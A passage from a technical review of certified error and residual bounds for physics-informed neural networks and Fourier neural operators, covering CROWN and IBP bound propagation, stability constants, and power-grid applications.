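The true maximum residual very probably fell, but the certificates don't prove it, because the new certified bound of 0.155 is slightly above the old sampled maximum of 0.134. They do prove that the error in the starting velocity rose, since the new sampled value of 0.0027 is above the old certified bound of 0.0016.

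The boundary results are the clearest evidence of reduced slack. With 5,000 splits for each network, the sampled error rose at both ends while the certified bound fell. The gap between them shrank by a factor of about 6 at x = −1 and 9 at x = 1.

It is harder to say how much the gap between the certified residual and the sampled maximum fell. The standard network's certified residual was still 3.61 after 130,000 splits, so the gap was about 37 times smaller for the adversarially trained network at a similar number of splits. But the paper lists the same running time, 280,000 seconds, for the adversarially trained network's 125,000 splits as for the standard network's two million, so one of these figures is probably wrong. If both runs used two million splits, the gap only halved. A separate plot of the first 125,000 splits of both runs also shows faster convergence after adversarial training.

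Eiras and colleagues attribute the faster convergence to regularisation, meaning that training favours simpler functions. Keeping the residual small around each point, not just at it, may reduce the network's curvature and therefore the slack. They did not report the weights or higher derivatives that would confirm this. They also could not train a network stably for Schrödinger's equation with this method, so the evidence comes from one equation.

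### Worst-case guarantees for power grids

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues put CROWN bounds into the loss of a network for a physical system. The problem is to choose the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading power lines or violating voltage and generator limits. They used simulated grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The input region contains every combination of demands in which each is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

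Some networks predict the generator settings, and a conventional iterative solver computes the rest of the grid's state. A verifier cannot propagate linear bounds through that solver, so it can check only the generator limits. Other networks predict the voltage at every bus. Explicit formulas then give the currents and power flows, so a verifier can check every operating limit.

For each limit, CROWN computes an upper bound on the worst violation over all demands, and the loss includes the average of these bounds. The formulas for power multiply voltages by currents, so the bounds use McCormick planes. Training takes 1,000 passes through the data, in three stages:

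1. For the first 50 passes, the network trains without bounds, so that it learns to predict reasonable solutions.
2. The loss then adds bounds on voltages and line currents. Reducing their ranges tightens the McCormick planes.
3. After 300 passes, the loss also adds bounds on generator power, which depend on those planes.

The comparison networks had the same architecture and an ordinary loss that penalised violations only at the training examples. Halfway through training, Giraud and colleagues removed half the weights from every network, so this pruning alone does not explain the differences. They then certified all the networks with α,β-CROWN.

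The table shows the worst violation of a generator's active-power limit for the voltage networks, on the grid's standard per-unit scale. The sampled values come from 5,000 test cases.

| Grid | Ordinary, sampled | CROWN in loss, sampled | Ordinary, certified | CROWN in loss, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.9 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 71.0 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.9 | 17.2 |
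| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The certified violations fell by factors of 10 to 820, while the sampled violations rose on three of the four grids and fell only slightly on the other. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from a smaller gap between the certified bound and the true worst case. Giraud and colleagues say that the bounds for the ordinary networks are so large partly because the relaxations are loose and a time limit of 100 or 300 seconds stopped the search early. But 5,000 samples can easily miss the worst case among hundreds of varying demands, so the true worst case may have fallen too. On the largest grid, the ordinary network's worst violation is known only to lie between 0.75 and 3,820.

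On the 57-bus grid, the certified bound on line overload fell from 10.96 to zero, which proves that the network's predictions don't overload any line anywhere in the input region. On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35, which Giraud and colleagues say may still be too high for widespread use.

For the networks that predict generator settings, the certified active-power violations fell by 45% to 89%. (The paper's text says at least 55%, but its own table shows about 45% on two of the grids.)

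By most measures, the networks lost little average accuracy. The score for closeness to the cheapest solution did not change for the generator-setting networks. For the voltage networks, it stayed at 97.2% on the smallest grid, fell from 99.9% to 98.8% and from 97.8% to 95.8% on the next two, and rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the largest. The match between predicted and actual demand at individual buses fell more on the largest grid, from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. Training the network for that grid took 28 hours instead of 20.

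These results show that CROWN bounds can work well in a loss despite the paradox, but the study did not test whether IBP would have worked better. Averaging the bounds also leaves some outliers. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had certified violations below 0.5% of capacity, while one generator's was 10.8%. A residual certificate depends on the worst point, so training a PINN would probably require a loss that gives more weight to the largest bounds.

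None of the PINN studies described so far include a certified residual bound in the loss. At ∂-CROWN's laptop speed of 0.035 seconds per box, bounding the Burgers residual on 1,000 boxes takes 35 seconds, so doing this at each of 6,000 training steps would take more than two days. Using a few randomly chosen boxes at each step would be much faster. A 2024 paper on stable controllers, cited in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, has already combined certified training with branch and bound.

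Tighter residual bounds would not fix every loose certificate. Hsiang and colleagues found that their residual bounds were tight, but most of their bounds on solution error were loose because the conversion from residuals to errors used worst-case assumptions.

### Choosing an architecture that is easier to certify

Some conditions can be built into the network. For the Allen-Cahn equation, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the input x with the pair sin(πx) and cos(πx). Both have the same values at x = −1 and x = 1, so the network is exactly periodic and the boundary condition needs no certificate.

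For Burgers' equation, one could write the solution as

u = −sin(πx) + t(1 − x²)N(t, x),

where N is the network. At t = 0 this gives the required initial velocity, and at x = ±1 it gives zero, whatever N computes. It would also prevent the rise in initial error seen with adversarial training. The drawback is a more complicated residual, because the second derivative of (1 − x²)N is

(1 − x²)N_xx − 4xN_x − 2N.

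The verifier has to bound these additional terms, which could loosen the residual bound, but the effect is unknown. The main benefit is removing the initial and boundary errors, since skipping those checks saves only minutes.

Choosing an activation involves a similar compromise. Squared ReLU, max(0, t)², has a first derivative that CROWN's ReLU lines can enclose, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at zero. The function also has no upper limit. Mukherjee and colleagues derive bounds for such networks in which a bound R on the input to a layer with weights A and biases b becomes a bound of (‖A‖R + ‖b‖)² on its output. With ‖A‖ = 2, b = 0 and inputs up to 1, the bound grows to 4, 64 and 16,384 over three layers. Tanh has neither drawback, so it suits second-order equations better.

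Smaller weights should reduce slack because they limit the network's curvature. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a loss term, max(0, L − L_max), that penalises a network if its estimated steepness L exceeds a chosen limit L_max. They introduced it to ensure that networks with vanishing training error converge to the true solution. The penalty would probably also tighten certificates, but they did not measure that.

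Their shallow networks with random hidden layers avoid the slack that builds up with depth. For a heat equation in three space dimensions, they estimated the steepness of networks of different widths by multiplying the norms of the two weight layers. With 30,000 training points, the estimate fell from 3,901 for 800 neurons to 582 for 1,600 and 198 for 6,400. The wider networks therefore had smaller weights overall, despite having more of them. The true solution changes by only a few units per unit of distance, so even 198 is a large overestimate.

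This measures steepness, but the slack in a second-order residual also depends on higher derivatives. The small certified residuals of these networks do not prove that the shallow design tightened the bounds, because the equations were also easier and no deep network was tested on the same problems. For the nonlinear Allen-Cahn equation, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to a PINN with eight hidden layers because they consider PINNs better suited to nonlinear equations.

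## From a bounded residual to a bounded solution error

A certified bound on the residual limits how much a network can violate its equation. Users usually want to know how far the output is from the true solution, which also depends on how sensitive that solution is to small disturbances in the equation.

Take the equation u′ = 5u with u(0) = 0, whose solution is zero at all times. Suppose a network starts at the right value but has a residual of 0.001 throughout. Its error e then satisfies e′ = 5e + 0.001, so

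e(t) = 0.0002 (exp(5t) − 1),

which reaches 4.4 at t = 2. If the equation is u′ = −5u instead, the same residual causes an error of at most 0.0002, because the equation damps errors. The residual certificate would be the same in both cases.

### Stability constants

For a linear equation, the link between residual and error takes a few lines to derive. Write the equation as 𝓛u = a, where 𝓛 contains the derivatives and a is the forcing. The network satisfies 𝓛u_θ = a + r, where r is its residual. Subtracting the two gives 𝓛e = r for the error e = u_θ − u. The error therefore solves the same kind of equation as u, with the residual as its forcing and the network's boundary and initial errors as its side conditions. Because the equation is linear, these three effects add up:

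error ≤ C_r ε_r + C_b δ_b + C_0 δ_0.

Here ε_r, δ_b and δ_0 are certified bounds on the residual, the boundary error and the initial error, all unsquared. Each C is a stability constant, which limits how much solution error one unit of the corresponding residual or error can cause. For a linear equation, the constants depend on the equation, the domain and how size is measured, but not on the network. Bound propagation supplies the three bounds, but the constants have to come from mathematical analysis.

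Hsiang and colleagues applied this formula to neural operators with a fixed input function. Their simplest case is the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = a, which describes a stretched string sagging under a load a, with fixed heights at x = 0 and x = L. The error satisfies −e″ = r. To bound it, they compare it with the parabola

φ(x) = x(L − x)/2,

which is zero at both ends and satisfies −φ″ = 1. Let w = δ_b + ε_r φ − e. At both ends w is at least zero, and in between −w″ = ε_r − r ≥ 0, so w is concave. A concave function that is nonnegative at both ends is nonnegative everywhere between them, so e ≤ δ_b + ε_r φ. The same argument applied to −e gives the lower bound. Since φ is largest at the midpoint, where it equals L²/8,

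max |e| ≤ (L²/8) ε_r + δ_b.

With L = 1, the certified residual of 0.1105 contributes 0.0138 to the error bound and the boundary error adds 0.0024, for a total of 0.0162. The network's actual error, measured against the exact solution, is 0.0031. The bound is about five times the actual error, although the residual certificate is accurate to about 0.00001.

The constant 1/8 can't be improved either, because a residual of 0.1105 at every point would cause an error of 0.0138. But a trained network's residual usually changes sign, so the effects of its positive and negative parts on the solution partly cancel. For example, a residual shaped like sin(2πx) causes an error only 0.025 times its height, a fifth of the bound. Faster oscillations of the same height cause even smaller errors.

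For the forcing in this test, the solution never exceeds 0.032 in magnitude, so the certificate guarantees the prediction only to within about half of the solution's peak.

### Resonance, growth and chaos

The same conversion gave much looser bounds for the other equations. In the table, "maximum" means the largest absolute value over the domain. L² means the square root of the integral of the squared value, which equals the root-mean-square value when the domain has size 1.

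| Equation | Norm | Certified residual | Certified solution error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one-dimensional | maximum | 0.1105 | 0.0162 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two-dimensional | maximum | 2.935 | 0.372 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz | maximum | 0.283 | 18.03 | 0.0007 |
| Burgers | L² | 0.270 | 1.023 | 0.0024 |

Only in the first row is the error bound smaller than the solution itself.

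The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, describes a steady vibration. With periodic boundary conditions on an interval of length 1, it resonates when κ is a multiple of 2π. At resonance, adding a wave of any height to a solution can leave the residual unchanged, so even a zero residual does not determine the solution. Hsiang and colleagues deliberately set κ² just 0.02 below the resonant value (8π)². Their formula then gives C_r ≈ 64, so a residual of 0.283 gives an error bound of 18.03. At κ = 7π, halfway between two resonances, C_r would be 0.0145 and the same residual would give a bound of about 0.004.

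The true solution in this test never exceeds 0.003 in magnitude, so predicting zero everywhere would give a far smaller error than the certificate allows. The bound is so loose because the stability constant has to cover the case where the whole residual is resonant, and here almost none of it is. When the residual is split into waves, the equation multiplies the resonant part, which has four wavelengths in the interval, by 50 and divides every other part by at least 276. The actual L² error is 0.00028, so the resonant part can be at most about 0.000006, out of a total L² residual of 0.118. A verifier could bound the resonant part separately, since it is an integral of the residual against a known wave, but the bound would need an accuracy of around 0.00001 to be useful.

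Burgers' equation is nonlinear, so its constants also depend on the prediction v. Hsiang and colleagues multiply the equation for the error by e and integrate over space, which gives

½ d/dt ‖e‖² = −ν‖e_x‖² − ½∫v_x e² dx + ∫r e dx,

where ‖e‖ is the L² norm and ν is the viscosity. Viscosity reduces the error. The term with v_x increases it wherever the predicted velocity falls with x, which is where the fluid is being compressed into a front. The last term adds new error from the residual. If γ is the largest growth rate that the first two terms can produce together, then

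d/dt ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖e‖ + ‖r‖.

Integrating this inequality gives a bound on the error at every later time, a result known as Grönwall's inequality. The growth rate γ depends on the predicted field, not on the unknown solution, so a verifier can bound it. Over 1,024 short time intervals, the bounds on γ ranged from about 1.5 to 9.6, and together they let an initial error grow by a factor of exp(4.65), or about 105. The certified initial error of 0.0023 therefore becomes 0.24, and the residual adds about 0.78, for a total bound of 1.02. This bound gives no useful information because it is larger than the L² norm of the true solution at the start, which is 0.79. The actual error, 0.0024, is close to the initial error bound, which suggests that the error grew much less than the bounds on γ allow.

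For the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the corresponding growth rate is at least 1/(4ν), which is 25 in their tests. Over 0.8 time units, this allows errors to grow by a factor of exp(20), or about 485 million. Better analysis cannot remove this factor in general, because small waves of the right length around the zero solution do grow at a rate of 25. Hsiang and colleagues therefore certified only the residual for this equation.

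### Better growth rates

For an ordinary differential equation u′ = F(u), the textbook bound uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast F can change as u changes. Over a time T,

error ≤ exp(KT) δ_0 + ((exp(KT) − 1)/K) ε_r.

A Lipschitz constant doesn't distinguish growth from decay. Both u′ = 5u and u′ = −5u have K = 5, so for the residual of 0.001 this formula gives an error bound of 4.4 in both cases, although the error for u′ = −5u is at most 0.0002.

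*Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) gives a rigorous residual-based upper bound on the error of PINNs for ordinary differential equations, with tests on two small problems, one of them from model-predictive control. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) gives bounds for most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones, and first-order linear partial differential equations. Some of its algorithms give tighter bounds than others but take longer to run.

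The missing sign can be restored with a one-sided Lipschitz condition,

(F(u) − F(v)) · (u − v) ≤ k |u − v|²,

where k may be negative. For u′ = −5u, k is −5, and the formula with k in place of K gives the correct value of 0.0002. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, use this condition on the part of the state space that matters. They also derive lower bounds on the error under a related monotonicity condition, so that the true error lies between two computable numbers. A lower bound can prove that a network is too inaccurate, which an upper bound never can.

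Partial differential equations need a growth rate for a whole function. Let S(t) be the operator that takes the state of a linear equation without forcing at time 0 to its state at time t, and suppose that its norm is at most M exp(ωt). If the boundary values are exact, the error satisfies

‖e(t)‖ ≤ M exp(ωt) ‖e(0)‖ + M ∫₀ᵗ exp(ω(t − s)) ‖r(s)‖ ds.

Hillebrecht and Unger took this approach in a second *Certified machine learning* (2022) paper, on partial differential equations. Their treatment of boundary errors required the equation to be exponentially stable, meaning that disturbances die out. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) removes that requirement. It extends the boundary error into the interior as a separate function, which adds two operator norms to the bound. It also gives a numerical method for computing these norms along with M and ω, which are hard to find by hand.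 The paper applies the result to Stokes flow, the slow flow of a viscous fluid.

These formulas are only as rigorous as the residual norm used in them. Gründler and colleagues point out that Hillebrecht and Unger evaluated that norm only at discrete points. A certified residual bound, such as one from ∂-CROWN, can replace those pointwise evaluations.

### Certified solution errors for trained PINNs

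Mukherjee and colleagues combined certified residuals with stability constants for several equations. Their main quantitative theorem makes four assumptions: the domain is closed and bounded, the equation has exactly one solution g, the candidate networks f belong to a compact set (for example, because they share a limit on steepness), and there is a stability constant C with

max |f − g| ≤ C × (size of the residual of f).

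The residual here includes the boundary and initial errors. If someone has evaluated it only at test points, the theorem gives

max |f − g| ≤ C (largest residual at the test points + ω(d)),

where d is the greatest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest test point, and ω(d) limits how much the residual can change over that distance. A certified residual R already covers the points in between, so ω(d) disappears and the bound becomes C × R. This final form is just the stability assumption with a certified number inserted, so most of the mathematical work lies in proving the assumption for each equation.

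For the Poisson equation in n dimensions, they take C = ρ²/(2n), where ρ is the radius of a ball that contains the domain. A unit square fits in a ball with ρ² = 1/2, so C is 1/8, the same value that Hsiang and colleagues use. The certified residual of 0.0321 and a boundary error of 0.00002 give a solution error bound of 0.00403. Hsiang and colleagues' two-dimensional bound is about 90 times larger because their model's residual is larger by about the same factor.

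The heat equation does not amplify errors, so the bound is the residual multiplied by the time span, plus the larger of the boundary and initial errors. With a time span of 1, this is 0.00316 + 0.00029 = 0.00345.

| Equation | Certified error bound | Reference error | Norm of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two-dimensional | 0.00403 | 0.00180 | maximum |
| Heat | 0.00345 | 0.00266 | maximum |
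| Wave | 0.000465 | 0.000251 | L² |
| Allen-Cahn | 0.0409 | 0.0219 | L² |
| Linear elasticity | 0.0155 | 0.0106 | L² of the error and its gradient |

The bounds are at most 2.3 times the reference errors, but for the first three equations this does not show that the bounds are tight, because the reference errors are themselves upper bounds. Mukherjee and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to bound the difference between the network and the known solution, so these values contain slack too. Their test of a heat equation in three space dimensions suggests that the slack is large. Networks of the same width differed from the exact solution by less than 0.0000001 at the test points. If the one-dimensional network is anywhere near as accurate, almost all of the 0.00266 is slack, and the true error is far below both the certified bound and the reference error, though the certificate would still be valid.

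The heat equation's reference error is a maximum according to the text but an L² value according to the table's caption. On an interval of length 1, the L² norm is never larger than the maximum, so the bound of 0.00345 holds in either norm. A separate L² formula for the same equation gave a looser bound of 0.00745 because its derivation allows errors to grow over time, although the heat equation damps them.

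For Allen-Cahn, the formula requires the L² norm of the residual, but the printed bound uses its maximum. On an interval of length 2, the L² norm can be √2 times the maximum. The 0.0409 therefore bounds the root-mean-square error, and the L² bound should be 0.058.

The wave bound needs a similar correction. Its proof uses an energy E that includes the term ½c∫v² dx, where c is a coefficient of the equation and v is the part of the error that vanishes on the boundary. This gives ‖v‖ ≤ √(2E/c), but the proof uses √(E/c). Restoring the factor of √2 raises the bound to at most 0.00066. The formula also divides by √c, so it gives no bound for the ordinary wave equation, where c is zero.

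The elasticity bound has a more serious gap. It requires a norm that measures how rapidly the boundary error varies along the edge, but the derivation bounds this norm by the error's maximum. A small boundary error that oscillates rapidly would violate that inequality.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the Van der Pol oscillator,

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −x₁ + μ(1 − x₁²)x₂,

over one unit of time. To certify its residual they used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The user proposes a limit, and the solver searches the whole domain for a point that violates it. The parameter μ controls stiffness, which here means how strongly the equation separates fast and slow motion.

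| μ | Error bound for x₁ | Error bound for x₂ | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0166 | 0.0169 | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 0.0162 | 0.0296 | 0.00021 |
| 3 | 0.0236 | 0.0694 | 0.00019 |
| 4 | 0.0306 | 0.128 | 0.00070 |
| 5 | 0.0413 | 0.232 | 0.00122 |

The bound on x₂ grows about fourteenfold from μ = 1 to μ = 5. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the bounds as increasingly conservative, which is true of the absolute gap between the bound and the reference error. Their ratio rises from 54 to 363 at μ = 3, then falls to about 190 because the network becomes less accurate.

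Even these results needed a more refined method than the textbook formula, which multiplies an initial error by 22,000 for a single Lipschitz constant of 5 and a time span of 2. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the time span into short intervals, enclosed the solution on each one, and used a matrix of constants that apply only within that enclosure.

### Maximum norms and integral norms

A bound based on the maximum residual can be much larger than the solution error. Suppose the residual of the one-dimensional Poisson equation on [0, 1] is 4.6 on a stretch of length 0.00001 and zero elsewhere. The formula with C_r = 1/8 gives an error bound of 0.58. But the error at any point is a weighted integral of the residual, and the weight is never more than 1/4. The error is therefore at most a quarter of the residual's integral, or about 0.00001.

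This weight is called the Green's function, and it also allows an L² residual to bound the maximum error. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the weighted integral gives

max |e| ≤ ‖r‖/√48 + δ_b.

Hsiang and colleagues certified an L² residual of 0.0552 for their one-dimensional Poisson operator. Inserting it here gives a maximum error of 0.0104, about a third below the published 0.0162, and requires no further verification.

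Integral norms need certificates too, since sampling only estimates them. AdaQuad, an adaptive method from Gründler and colleagues, certifies bounds on the L² norm, other integral norms, and Sobolev norms, which also include first and second derivatives. Stability estimates for differential equations often use these norms. Mukherjee and colleagues used a simpler method that squares the certified maximum on each box, multiplies it by the box's area, and adds up the results. This reduced their L² bound for the heat equation from 0.00745 to 0.00363, though certifying the residual took almost twice as long.

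Changing the norm can also remove exponential growth from the error bound. For Burgers' equation with periodic boundaries, the convection term moves error without increasing its total absolute value, and viscosity can only reduce that total. The integral of |e| therefore grows no faster than the integral of |r|. With Hsiang and colleagues' certified values, the mean absolute error is at most 0.0023 + 0.2703, or about 0.27, at any time up to t = 1, compared with the L² bound of 1.02. The new bound is still about a hundred times the actual error, and by t = 1 the solution's mean absolute value has decayed below it.

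An integral bound on the error, like one on the residual, allows large values in small regions. An engineer who must keep the peak stress in a part below a limit therefore needs a bound on the maximum error.

### Enclosing the solution between two networks

The Poisson argument encloses the true solution between two explicit functions, u_θ − (δ_b + ε_r φ) and u_θ + (δ_b + ε_r φ). The parabola φ is a worst-case choice, and a function fitted to the actual residual could be much closer to the solution. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) train such functions for ordinary differential equations of the form u′ = f(t, u) with u(0) = a.

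They look for a sub-solution p and a super-solution q, which satisfy

p′ ≤ f(t, p),  p(0) ≤ a,
q′ ≥ f(t, q),  q(0) ≥ a.

If p ≤ q throughout and f is continuous between them, the equation has a solution that stays between the two. In outline, a solution that starts below q can rise above it only by crossing it. Where they meet, the solution's slope is f(t, q), which is at most the slope of q, so the solution can't cross. (The full proof first raises q slightly to make the inequality strict.) The theorem also proves that a solution exists, which is an assumption in the stability estimates above.

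The method first trains an ordinary PINN û. Two more networks then learn how far the lower and upper curves should be from û. A scaled output layer keeps both distances between 0 and a user-chosen tolerance, so the maximum width of the enclosure is fixed in advance. The training loss is a smooth approximation of the worst violation of the inequalities. It can still be reduced after the inequalities hold, so further training leaves a safety margin. Without this smoothing, Tanaka and Yatabe could not obtain any valid pair of curves.

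A verifier then checks the inequalities with interval arithmetic. It starts with about 100 time intervals and halves any interval where the result is undecided. This step usually takes a few seconds, while training the two bounding networks takes 3 to 15 minutes.

No stability constant appears, but the equation's sensitivity still matters. If r is the residual of û, the distance w from û to the upper curve must satisfy

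w′ ≥ f(t, û + w) − f(t, û) − r.

For u′ = −5u and a residual of at most 0.001, a constant distance of 0.0002 is enough. For u′ = 5u, w has to grow like exp(5t), as the true error can. The inequality has the advantage of using the sensitivity near the predicted solution at each moment rather than the worst value over a large region.

Tanaka and Yatabe first tested the logistic equation, u′ = u(1 − u/2) with u(0) = 0.5, which describes a population approaching its limit. Ordinary PINN training often converged to a wrong solution until they added a penalty that discourages unstable solutions. After they trained the bounding networks for 300 passes, verification succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials with a tolerance of 1/64, in 13% to 25% with 1/128, and in none with 1/256. They infer that the error of û is probably between 1/256 and 1/128. Failure at the smallest tolerance is weaker evidence than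 success at the larger ones, because imperfect training of the two bounding networks or loose interval bounds could also cause it.

The method can also enclose the time at which a solution becomes infinite. The solution of u′ = t² + u² with u(0) = 0 becomes infinite shortly after t = 2. Tanaka and Yatabe substituted u = φ/(2 − t), which removes most of the steep growth, and verified an enclosure of φ up to t = 1.9375. This proves that u is still finite at that time and is at least 14.893. From then on u′ ≥ u², so u must become infinite within 1/14.893 time units. The blow-up time therefore lies between 1.9375 and 2.005.

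The theorem and the tests cover a single first-order equation. For systems, the crossing argument fails without further conditions, because each component's slope also depends on the other components, which may lie anywhere within their own enclosures.

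## Bounds for neural operators

A neural operator takes the initial condition or forcing term as input and returns the whole solution, so one trained network can handle many problems, while a PINN represents a single solution. This makes the input region harder to describe, because it is a set of functions, each with values at infinitely many points.

### The Fourier neural operator

The most widely used design is the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025), in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, describe in detail. Each layer receives a function z(x), usually with several channels. It splits z into waves of different frequencies, multiplies each low-frequency wave by a learned number, discards the other waves, and adds the results back together. It then adds an ordinary linear term at each point and applies the activation. On an interval of length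 1, the new function is

σ(W z(x) + b + ∫ κ(x − y) z(y) dy),  κ(t) = Σₖ Rₖ exp(2πikt).

The kernel κ is the sum of the retained waves, and the multipliers Rₖ are the learned numbers.

The software stores z at N equally spaced points and replaces the integral with an average over them, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. The same weights work for any N, so a user can run the network on a finer grid than the training grid.

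### What a grid certificate covers

On a fixed grid of N points, an FNO is an ordinary network that maps N numbers to N numbers. Splitting the input into waves, scaling them and recombining them are all linear steps, so together they multiply the input by one large matrix. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) uses this to translate ten small FNOs exactly into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver. The networks had 85 to 117 parameters and grids of 8 to 32 points. They predicted the concentration of a substance that drifts, spreads and decays. This concentration should never become negative.

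Z3 proved this for two of the six networks without ReLU neurons and found counterexamples for the other four. Of the four networks with ReLU, it found a counterexample for one and ran out of time on the other three. With 128 points and 32 channels, each layer's matrix would have 4,096 rows and columns, which Baheri and Laguna Peralta consider far too large for their method. They suggest giving the translated network to α,β-CROWN instead.

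A faster verifier would still cover only inputs and outputs at N points. Hsiang and colleagues constructed an example in which this matters. The grid has eight points, x = 0, 1/8, ..., 7/8. The network is a single linear Fourier layer with R₀ = 1, R₁ = R₋₁ = 1/2 and all other multipliers zero, so it keeps the average of its input, halves the slowest wave and removes everything else. The input and the perturbation are

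a(x) = sin(2πx),  r(x) = (ε/2)(1 − cos(16πx)),  with ε = 0.2.

The perturbation r reaches 0.2 halfway between neighbouring grid points, but it is zero at all eight of them because cos(16πx) equals 1 there. A grid verifier therefore receives the same eight numbers for a and a + r. But the integral also depends on the values between the grid points. The network keeps the average of r, which is ε/2, and removes the rest, which is a fast wave. The output changes from ½ sin(2πx) to ½ sin(2πx) + 0.1, a shift of ε/2 everywhere, including at the grid points.

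Running the network on 16 points would reveal this shift, but a perturbation with twice the frequency would vanish at all 16. Grid bounds can still be wide enough. For example, if a verifier let each of the eight values move by up to 0.2, its output range would include the shift. Nothing guarantees this in general, because the average over grid points only approximates the integral.

Researchers also disagree about how well a trained FNO works on other grids. *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025) tested FNOs on three equations at several resolutions and found that models trained at one resolution did not achieve low error at every other resolution. Some predictions contained spurious fine ripples that grew over successive time steps. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026) lists both successes and failures from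 earlier work. Duruisseaux and colleagues trace many negative results to poor tuning, such as keeping too many frequencies. The activations then create frequencies that the grid cannot represent, and these reappear as errors in the lower frequencies. Either way, a certificate for one grid is weak evidence about the model's behavior on another.

### Bound functions and guaranteed integrals

Hsiang and colleagues instead certify the continuous operator, with its integrals intact. The input can be any function a that stays between the functions a_L and a_U and whose slope never exceeds M_a. They obtain two functions that enclose the output at every x for every such input.

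Function-space IBP divides the domain into Q cells of width h. For each cell, it stores an interval for the value of z at the left end and an interval for the slope of z throughout the cell. The linear terms and activations follow the ordinary IBP rules, with the chain rule for slopes. For the integral, the verifier splits the kernel into its positive part κ⁺ and negative part κ⁻, which gives the upper bound

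b + ∫ [κ⁺(x − s) z_U(s) + κ⁻(x − s) z_L(s)] ds.

The lower bound swaps z_U and z_L. The verifier bounds the slope of the result by replacing κ with κ′, since differentiating the integral with respect to x affects only the kernel. The kernel is a known sum of waves, so its derivatives are known too.

A computer still has to approximate these integrals by sums, a procedure called quadrature. Ordinary software ignores the approximation error, but a certificate has to include it. If the integrand may have kinks, or if the input is uncertain, the verifier uses two sample points per cell, at about 21% and 79% of its width. A point in the cell is on average 0.128h from the nearer sample, and the integrand can change by at most its slope times that distance. The total error is therefore at most

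0.128 h² Σⱼ Mⱼ,

where Mⱼ limits the integrand's slope on cell j. The verifier adds this amount to the upper bound and subtracts it from the lower one. For an integrand on [0, 1] with slope up to 10 and a million cells, the correction is about 0.0000013.

When the input is a fixed smooth function and the activation is tanh, a much smaller correction is enough. A Gauss–Legendre rule with n sample points integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 exactly. On an interval of half-width h, its error is at most

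(16/3) h M 4⁻²ⁿ,

where M limits the integrand's size on a disk of radius 4h in the complex plane. Each additional point divides this limit by 16.

A simple rectangle rule left an uncertainty of 3.02 in the output of a two-layer FNO for the two-dimensional Poisson equation, tested on a fixed input. The Gauss–Legendre rule reduced this to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ in 25 seconds, not counting rounding errors, which are vastly larger. Arb, a library that also encloses rounding errors, would have taken an estimated five to six days for the same task.

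The last step extends the bounds from the nodes to the points between them. If the output at node xⱼ lies between y_L and y_U, and its slope on the cell is at most M in magnitude, then

y_L − M(x − xⱼ) ≤ y(x) ≤ y_U + M(x − xⱼ)

at every x in the cell. Q is therefore different from the grid size N on which a user runs the network. Changing N changes the discrete network, while increasing Q only tightens the bounds on the same continuous operator. With a small Q, the certificate is loose but still valid.

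### CROWN with a function as its input

Ordinary CROWN bounds an output by a weighted sum of the values in an earlier layer. The function-space version bounds the output at a point x by

d + p z(x) + ∫ c(s) z(s) ds.

The number p is the weight on the value at x itself, and the function c gives the weights on all other points. The backward pass starts with d = 0, p = 1 and c = 0. For a layer with one channel, substituting its linear part gives

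p_new = W p,  c_new(t) = W c(t) + κ(x − t) p + ∫ κ(s − t) c(s) ds,

and d absorbs the bias terms. This step is exact apart from the quadrature error, which the verifier includes. At an activation, the verifier chooses the upper or lower line separately at each s, according to the sign of c(s). At the input, it replaces a(s) with a_U(s) where c(s) is positive and with a_L(s) where it is negative, if it is computing an upper bound.

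In the eight-point example, the network has no pointwise term, so p is 0 and c(s) = 1 + cos(2π(x − s)), which is never negative. If the input can be anything between a and a + r, the upper bound is the integral of c(s)(a(s) + r(s)), which equals ½ sin(2πx) + 0.1, the exact output for a + r.

Tighter bounds again take much more computation. With Q points along each of d axes, function-space IBP takes O(Q^d log Q) operations, because the fast Fourier transform handles all nodes together. CROWN needs a separate backward pass for each of the Q^d output cells, so it takes O(Q^(2d) log Q) operations. On a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, Q^(2d) is about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, 256 times its value for a one-dimensional run with about a million cells. Hsiang and colleagues therefore used CROWN only in one dimension.

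### How tight the robustness bounds are

The robustness test bounded the range of the output when the input function could change by up to 0.001 in either direction at every point. The table gives the width of the certified range and its ratio to the width found by sampling. All runs used one NVIDIA B300 GPU.

| Equation | Method | Certified width | Certified/sampled | Time | Memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
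| Poisson, one-dimensional | IBP | 0.00536 | 56 | 0.55 s | 3.8 |
| Poisson, one-dimensional | CROWN | 0.000469 | 4.9 | 31 min | 18.7 |
| Helmholtz | IBP | 0.161 | 1.61 | 0.08 s | 1.2 |
| Helmholtz | CROWN | 0.137 | 1.37 | 4 min | 9.1 |
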